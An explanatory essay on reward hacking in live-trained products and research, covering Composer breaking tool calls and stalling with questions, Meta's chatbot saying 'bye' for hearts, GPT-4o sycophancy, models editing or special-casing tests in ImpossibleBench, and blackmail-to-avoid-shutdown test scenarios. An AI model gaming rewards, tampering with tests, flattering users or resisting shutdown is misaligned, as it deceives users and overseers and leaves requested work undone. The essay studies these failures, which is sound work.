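The training experiments lasted hundreds of steps, and in most of them the researchers had some independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A product that learns from its users runs for much longer, and its developers may see only what people click, keep or complain about. Few companies publish what goes wrong under these conditions, but Cursor has described two exploits that its coding model, Composer, found while programmers were using it.

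### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's model Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Such models learn mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the updated model, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The whole process takes about five hours, so the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. According to Jackson and colleagues, training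 on an older version's sessions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product at the same time. For Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

Whether an edit survives is a better sign of quality than whether someone clicked "accept". But the survival rate can rise because a model avoids difficult edits. Suppose 80 of 100 edits survive, and the model then stops making the ten riskiest, five of which would have survived. The rate rises from 80 to 83 percent, but the user gets five fewer useful edits. Both exploits that Cursor found were ways of avoiding difficult work.

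### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls*, which are structured instructions to other programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example was then discarded and it received no negative reward.

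A simplified sum shows why this paid. If success earns +1, failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0, an attempt with a chance of success *q* has an expected reward of

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1,

which is below zero whenever *q* is below one half. Dodging then beats trying. Now suppose Composer gets 60 easy tasks, with an 80 percent chance of success on each, and 40 hard ones, with a 30 percent chance.

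| What it does with the hard tasks | Tasks solved | Total reward, dodges discarded | Total reward, dodges scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries them | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Breaks the tool call | 48 | 36 | −4 |

Dodging raises the reward from 20 to 36, even though the model solves 12 fewer tasks. It also makes the model look more reliable, because the success rate among recorded attempts rises from 60 to 80 percent.

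Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If breaking a tool call to avoid the task scores −1, the same as failing, then trying the task has a higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of success.

Scoring inaction as zero isn't always a mistake. The illustrative reward for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, also gives zero for showing no suggestion, but the programmer can then carry on typing, whereas a broken tool call means that a job someone asked for doesn't get done.

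In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to repair because asking a question is sometimes the right thing to do. In the simplified calculation, a question worth zero would earn more reward than editing only if the edit was more likely to fail than succeed. A quirk in Cursor's actual reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

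Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but it has not published the new formula. One possible repair is to subtract a small penalty *c* from the reward for each question. Asking then scores higher than editing only when 2*q* − 1 is less than −*c*, which means *q* is below (1 − *c*)/2. With a penalty of 0.4, the model would ask when its chance of a good edit was under 30 percent. Penalising questions as heavily as failed edits would make it guess at ambiguous requests. A stable editing rate doesn't prove that the model asks at the right times, since it could ask the usual number of questions at the wrong ones.

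### Do real users catch reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that hacking is "harder for the model to get away with" there. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so an attempted hack annoys them and in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

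That condition is the main problem with the argument, and neither exploit fits the argument very well. Programmers may have been irritated by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those sessions, so the irritation couldn't affect the reward. The needless questions were discovered because someone was tracking how often Composer made edits. The claim is reasonable for failures that users notice and the company measures. The best test of it for other failures comes from Meta.

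Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which would receive hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned live users to them. Each version handled at least a million prompts.

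| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have a heart, so the chatbots learned to say goodbye. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The third version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to someone who was still typing.

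The exploit was plainly visible to real users, but the feedback that Meta was measuring went up. In Cooper, the experiment with mathematics problems, the static reward model failed because it gave high scores to wrong answers. Meta's reward model predicted hearts accurately, but hearts were a weak measure of how much the chatbot helped. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, and it correctly predicted that the new versions would get more.

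The harm to users is less certain than the table suggests. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements, and some users may have liked a more cheerful chatbot. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A 28 percent rise in hearts means only 28 more per 100,000 messages, so the people who disliked the change may have been among the great majority who never react. Han and colleagues found the repeated goodbyes by reading replies. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a model can't earn hearts with unhelpful replies.

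### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a reward changed ChatGPT in ways nobody intended. In both cases, the company's staff chose the rewards, trained new versions and decided when to release them, so the model was not learning on its own. This process is slower than Composer's and gives people more chances to step in.

In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited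 sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the advantage of flattery is

0.6*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*) = *w* − 0.4.

When the weight *w* is 0.1, training favours frankness over flattery. Adding 0.15 to *w* doesn't change that, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. But three such changes raise *w* to 0.55, and training then favours flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

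Before release, the update did well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use, including user feedback, had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. This partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use exposed within about two days what the tests had missed. But the numerical feedback that a learning system would train on had favoured the new version, and a product on Composer's schedule could have shipped nine more updates in those two days.

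OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and block a release over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results were good.

The second case took much longer to solve. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained models for it with a reward for a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often than before. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all answers and 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

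Some of this was to be expected, since the personality's instructions called for playful language. But when the company compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked. The reward was supposed to measure playfulness, and mentioning goblins was an easy way to score well on it.

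The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where nobody was rewarding it. Mentions of goblins in those answers rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks it made this worse by reusing its models' answers, many of which contained goblins, as examples for later training. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to keep them out.

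The investigation began because users found the model overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Test scores and training measurements had shown no sign of a problem. "Goblin" was easy to track because it is an unusual word that can be counted. If a reward had favoured slight overconfidence instead, the problem would have been harder to find because there would have been no particular word to search for.

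### What the success stories measure

Cursor reports success with Tab, its other live-trained product. According to Jackson and colleagues, the new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept its suggestions at a 28 percent higher rate.

The reward closely tracks the acceptance rate, so a rise in the rate mainly shows that the training worked. As with Composer's edits, the rate could also have risen because the model made fewer suggestions. It is somewhat reassuring that, given the same number of opportunities, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before and dismiss far fewer. The model makes 0.79 times as many suggestions and the acceptance rate is 1.28 times as high, which gives 1.01 times as many accepted suggestions. If the old acceptance rate was 25 percent, for instance, the number of unwanted suggestions fell by 28 percent. Fewer interruptions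 are a noticeable benefit to programmers, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was any good.

GitHub had trouble with the same measure in Copilot, a similar product. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. When it later trained a model by reinforcement learning, an early version made its suggestions too long by padding them with comments, until the developers penalised unnecessary ones.

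Rewarding acceptance favours short suggestions because each added line is another chance for an error. If each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the first line alone is right 90 percent of the time, but all five are right only 59 percent of the time. Under Tab's illustrative reward of *p* − 0.25 per suggestion, five separate lines would earn 3.25 in total, while a single five-line block would earn 0.34. Tab's real reward takes account of a suggestion's size, presumably to avoid this.

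Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, looked for this bias in data from 535 programmers who used Copilot. They trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Then they gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, each cut off at every possible length, and checked which length it rated highest. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-rated version ended in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token. The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so part of the bias may have come from Copilot.

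Lyft has had the strongest success, partly because of its method. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes a program that estimates how much an available driver can expect to earn from any place and time. Suppose it estimates $225 for a driver in Oakland at 7 am, and the driver then takes a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco where the estimate is $200. The total is $245, which is $20 more than expected, so the program slightly raises its estimate for Oakland at that time. Every few seconds, it uses the latest estimates to match waiting riders with drivers.

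The reward is always the fare, so it is static even though the system never stops learning. This seems to have done no harm. A fare is real money paid for a completed trip, and the program can only match drivers with riders. Azagirre and colleagues also rejected deep neural networks for the estimates because they considered such networks too opaque for a critical system.

Lyft tested its new matching method on outcomes that the method's reward doesn't count. For weeks, the company switched the method on and off for all the riders and drivers in a region at once, because drivers matched by one method affect the supply for the other. With the new method on, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13 percent, cancellations by riders fell by 3 percent and five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. These measures are close to what riders want. The best-known result, more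 than $30 million a year in added revenue, is an estimate from the company's internal models and measures what Lyft wants. The published table of results leaves out drivers' earnings, although the reward consists of those earnings.

### Gaps in the companies' reports

Neither Cursor nor Lyft compared its system with a frozen copy of itself, though Behdin and colleagues cite both systems as evidence that deployed systems should never stop learning. Cursor compared the new Tab with the previous model. Lyft compared its system with an older method that ignored where a trip would leave the driver, so the gain combines the effects of looking ahead and learning live. A fairer test would have used a version that also looked ahead but kept its estimates fixed for a week or more, as Azagirre and colleagues say earlier systems did.

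A frozen copy would also help reveal slow exploits. When a company compares each release only with the one before, every release can look like an improvement while the product gets worse in a way that no test measures. If some users kept the original version for six months, the company could compare them with other users on outcomes outside the reward, such as how often code needs fixing later. However, those users would miss any real improvements made during that time.

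Cursor described two exploits but did not report how many updates it had shipped or how many sessions each exploit affected, so the base rate is unknown. At one update every five hours, it could ship about 1,750 in a year. Two exploits would be a good record over that many updates but alarming in the first ten. Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and they probably prefer the ones they fixed.

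A company could estimate how many exploits remain undiscovered with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team of reviewers finds ten exploits in a product, a second team independently finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so its eight exploits are probably about 40 percent of the total, which suggests there are 20. The teams have found 14 between them, leaving about six. This would be an underestimate if some exploits were hard for both teams to find. None of these companies has published such an estimate.

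### Outside evidence from social media feeds

Researchers outside the companies have come closest to filling these gaps for recommender systems, which select the posts people see on social media. Posts appear on users' screens, so a browser extension can collect them without the platform's help. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering over a post. Researchers can compare that ranking with what users say they want.

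In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter, now called X, whose algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement. They asked 806 users about the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

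More recent evidence comes from *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared each person's answers with two feeds, one from accounts the person followed and one assembled by the algorithm. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be in the algorithm's feed than posts that matched them. People engage more with things they disagree with, and the algorithm treats that engagement as a sign of interest.

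Replies may have caused much of the damage. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that replies make up less than 7 percent of interactions on X but count for much more than likes. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the system's reply prediction had been the largest cause. He said that X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut such content by an order of magnitude. The study's data predate that change, so they can't confirm his claim. If he is right, the engineers fixed this reward much as Cursor fixed Composer's, by changing how much a particular behaviour counted.

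In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based order. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds built from young adults' stated preferences differed more from the engagement feed than a random feed did.

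Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the feed is for. If X wants to show people what they care about, its algorithm was earning proxy reward by failing at that goal. If X wants to keep people on the site so it can sell advertising, engagement may serve that goal quite well. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since people may claim to want serious news and then be bored by it. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan posts but might also show people more of what they already agreed with.

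Replacing the ranking on real feeds is a better test than asking people what they would prefer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives, most of them meant to reduce hostility between political camps. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

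So a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement, but users didn't enjoy the feed more. A separate two-month experiment at Northwestern University (2026) had a more encouraging result. A feed that gave less weight to extreme users reduced toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, language models and other classifiers picked out the desirable posts. No algorithm was learning to maximise the classifiers' scores, and the people writing posts had no reason to aim for them. If a platform adopted such a ranking, over months its users could learn to write, and its algorithm could learn to promote, posts that the classifiers wrongly rate as constructive.

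## Abstraction: scoring the purpose instead of the surface

Several exploits found in real products worked because a reward responded to an answer's surface features. Meta's chatbot earned hearts by saying "bye", and ChatGPT scored well on playfulness by mentioning goblins. An obvious remedy is to score the purpose directly, so that a goodbye or a goblin counts only if it makes the answer better. Here, *abstraction* means stating or testing a goal by its general purpose or rule, not by surface features.

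Suppose a user asks for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and the reward is one point for each of five tests the function passes. A program that stores the five expected answers gets full marks. If the reward depended on giving the right answer for every whole number, storing those answers would fail, and so would any other trick that relies on knowing which five numbers are in the tests. A ban on stored answers would block only that one trick. In Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, policies kept evading narrow bans of this kind.

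But nobody can run a program on every whole number, so the abstract criterion needs a stand-in, such as more tests, a proof or a judge's opinion, and that stand-in may have exploitable features of its own.

### Right reward, wrong lesson

An agent can learn the wrong thing because its reward is too superficial, or because it draws a superficial lesson from a good reward. In the Atari video game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. The reward is too superficial because it includes points for punching the monkeys, and agents learn to fight instead of rescuing the joey. In Atari's Pong, a simple version of table tennis, points come from getting the ball past the opponent, which is the whole purpose of the game. Agents still learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They can play well this way because the computer opponent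 moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it.

A high score doesn't reveal this shortcut, and neither do the usual maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) exposed the shortcut by altering the game. They had no access to the source code, so they overwrote values in the game's memory as it ran. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is.

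The table gives average scores for agents trained with a standard method, PPO, and for people who had practised only the original games.

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
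| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The Pong agent went from winning easily to losing badly on the altered game, although an agent trained on that version could win. The other results are harder to interpret. Boxing with one arm was harder for people too. In Kangaroo, even an agent trained on the safe version scored nothing, so the original agent's score of zero doesn't show that it had learned a shortcut. The safe version had no monkeys to punch, and neither agent had learned to reach the joey. Some of the human averages come from only three players.

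A drop in score is the strongest evidence of a shortcut when the altered game is easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on simplified games and tested them on about 130 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. People improved on 13 of the games, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the standard agent least affected by the changes, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The researchers had chosen games where most agents already did badly after the change, so the study shows that shortcuts occur in many games but not how common they are overall.

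Some agents received a more abstract view of the screen, as a list of objects with their positions and sizes instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour made little difference to these agents. The best of them, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Most of the others still did much worse when the objects behaved differently. This makes sense, because an agent can rely on the opponent's paddle just as heavily when it receives the paddle as a labelled object as when it sees pixels.

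These agents had learned only one game, whereas a language model has read a great deal about tennis. Still, the Pong result is relevant to Byrnes's point that an agent that never stops learning can correct such mistakes. An agent that relied on the shortcut can learn the altered game, but it would lose a lot of points first, and nobody could have predicted this from its score before the change.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, is meant to rule out memorised shortcuts by making each problem new. In the original puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. A good result is evidence that a system can find an abstract rule, but not that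 it will follow one when breaking it scores better.

### When the instructions and the tests disagree

*ImpossibleBench* addresses that question for programming. It takes short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and faults in real software projects from SWE-bench, both established benchmarks, and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. One kind of alteration changes a single expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3. The other keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different answer, so that no ordinary function can pass both.

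The instructions tell the model to give the description priority and not to modify the tests. An honest solution fails the tests, so the share of problems a model passes is its cheating rate. To make sure honest solutions fail on SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered problem whose tests still passed with the official fix or with no fix at all.

When one expected answer was changed on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of problems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 percent and o3 on 39 percent. The models cheated much less on the short puzzles, where GPT-5's rate was only 2.9 percent.

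The Claude models usually cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. These three methods comply with the instruction to leave the tests alone but defeat its purpose.

Clearer instructions reduced cheating. The loosest version asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On puzzles with two conflicting tests, switching from the loosest version to the strictest cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent, and o3's from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. When the instructions simply left out the request to pass the tests, both models still cheated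 more than 85 percent of the time, so they apparently had to be told which goal took priority. The wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent under looser instructions and 54 percent under strict ones.

The researchers also tried hiding the tests. This nearly eliminated cheating, but the models solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable problems. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored normal performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop subtler tricks.

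These rates are for models from 2025, and newer ones can behave very differently. In Vaid's 2026 experiments with a faulty test, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and agents using one OpenAI model rarely did unless they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Those experiments used different problems and instructions, so the two sets of results don't measure a trend.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

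Instructions have to be repeated in each session, so developers would prefer a model that had learned to look for a rule's purpose. The best evidence that training can do something like this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier research, AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used this test and two similar ones, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training.

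| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% or less |

The advice came from ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model could only talk. These conversations look little like an AI agent reading a company's email and deciding whether to blackmail someone, but many of the same principles apply. The advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios resembling the agent's situation, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

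The difference mattered more outside the three tests. Training on scenarios similar to the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in an audit of general misbehaviour. Training on something close to the test is therefore risky, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it, and static rewards have the same weakness.

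Good explanations were essential. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no extra training. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

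None of this shows that a model will resist learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues say they "do not claim (or believe)" that their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in training environments that encourage it. The improvements did persist through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks meant to make the model less harmful. A system that learns during deployment may be rewarded for less desirable behavior for months.

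Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect it only in narrow settings. This is partly compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because their training on similar scenarios also generalised poorly.

A sharper conflict comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested training on documents about AI behaviour before the final stages of a model's training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of conversation and agentic work, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. OpenAI describes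 the results as early and limited to one model, and hopes that other versions of the method will do better. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is hard to say why only one succeeded.

A model that does well on the original tests can still misbehave in many other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

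### The judge behind an abstract criterion

A program can check whether an answer contains a citation, but a more abstract reward, such as one for being accurate and helpful, needs a judge. The judge is usually another language model, and it may give higher scores to certain words, long answers or a confident tone. Training can then teach the policy to use these features to raise its score.

The effect is hard to study because nobody knows all of a judge's preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding known preferences to the reward. They took an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a small model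 with each feature on two sets of tasks, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

Self-praise did the most damage in medicine. The model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. When self-praise earned a bonus, the model scored 36.1 after training, which was lower than its score before training.

The model began hacking after 68 to 478 steps, and it tended to start sooner when the favoured feature was already associated with successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature appearing in a successful answer divided by the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one. In the instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which had a ratio of 1.09, and at step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. The pattern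 rests on only six runs, but it is worrying for abstract criteria because a judge of overall quality is likely to favour features that normally accompany quality, and a policy may find those preferences first.

Shao and colleagues compared one general rubric for all research questions with criteria written for each question after a web search. Both stayed fixed for 500 training steps.

| Reward | Scientific literature | Health | Research questions | General research | Average |
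|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Criteria based on a web search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The general rubric improved one result and lowered the other three. All the training questions were about scientific literature, which may explain the one improvement. The experiment doesn't show that the policy was exploiting the judge, because a vague rubric can also fail by giving too little guidance.

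More detailed criteria still depend on a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics written for individual medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on the medical questions, while with a strong one it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion.

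A better judge did not fix what the rubrics left out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but evaluators who rated the answers without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In this case, asking the abstract question of how good an answer was revealed a failure that the detailed rubrics missed.

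Other evidence favours an overall judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which rubric scores correlated with the true ranking of answers at only 0.15, compared with 0.91 when judges picked the better of two answers. They also report that rubrics written by language models tend to focus on format and length and neglect unstated requirements, such as whether a task is feasible. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earned full reward because a model-written rubric omitted or only partly specified something essential.

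A general criterion lets the judge's preferences affect the score more, while a list of specific criteria is more likely to leave something out. In both cases, developers can watch for reward hacking by having a second, stronger judge score the same answers, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores are always 0.1 higher, the two judges have different standards. If the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the policy is probably learning the training judge's preferences. This check works less well if the judges share a preference, because the policy can then raise both scores by catering to it.

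### Stable principles above changing details

Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of criteria in layers. General principles such as factual accuracy, safety and following instructions would stay the same throughout training, while detailed criteria for each task would change as the model improved. The stable layer would also make progress easier to measure, because if every criterion keeps changing, a higher score may only mean that the marking has become easier.

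For a medical assistant, the upper layer might contain the principles that advice should be true and safe. This month, the lower layer might include a criterion for mentioning a particular drug interaction that the model often omits, to be removed once the model mentions it reliably. If the model then started adding irrelevant warnings to every answer, someone could write a criterion against that without changing the principles.

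Much depends on how the layers are combined. Suppose accuracy counts for 20 percent of the reward and ten equally weighted details make up the rest. An answer with nine of the details and a false central claim scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An accurate answer with six details scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, so training favours the false one. If accuracy is instead a condition for any reward, and the details alone set the score, the false answer gets 0 and the accurate one 0.6. Chen and colleagues describe at least one large collection of rubrics that already uses this kind of veto.

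The veto depends heavily on the judge recognizing false claims, though. If the policy learns to write false claims that the judge accepts 70 percent of the time, the false answer scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average and ranks first again.

The layered design remains largely untested as a defence against reward hacking. Chen and colleagues find partial support for it in a system that combines criteria shared across text, images, video and audio with task-specific ones, but they describe methods for deciding what should stay fixed and what should change as "largely underdeveloped". The training method of Shao and colleagues resembles the layered design in that it keeps an initial set of criteria and adds evolving ones. Removing the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to two points on average, and the gap widened as training went on. But the initial criteria were also specific to each question,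 so the result supports changing the details but does not test placing general principles above them.

A direct test would train the same model with principles alone, details alone, and both together, and run long enough for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses. It should also compare a fixed judge with one that developers retrain or replace, because even a lasting principle such as "be accurate" is a static reward if the same judge model scores it throughout.

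## Underspecification: as a cause of hacking and as a test of it

Researchers use "underspecification" for two things. An *underdetermined goal* occurs when a training signal fits several goals equally well, so a system can learn the wrong one without making any mistakes in training. An *incomplete task* is an instruction that leaves out something the system needs. Benchmark designers write such instructions on purpose to see whether a system works out what is missing or asks. An underdetermined goal can cause reward hacking, but it is much less clear whether incomplete tasks can help prevent it.

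### Goals that come apart in new situations

CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin normally sits at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, and training on them cannot show which goal the designers meant. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the test of moving the coin to find out what an agent had learned. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test with the coin in the middle of the level, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

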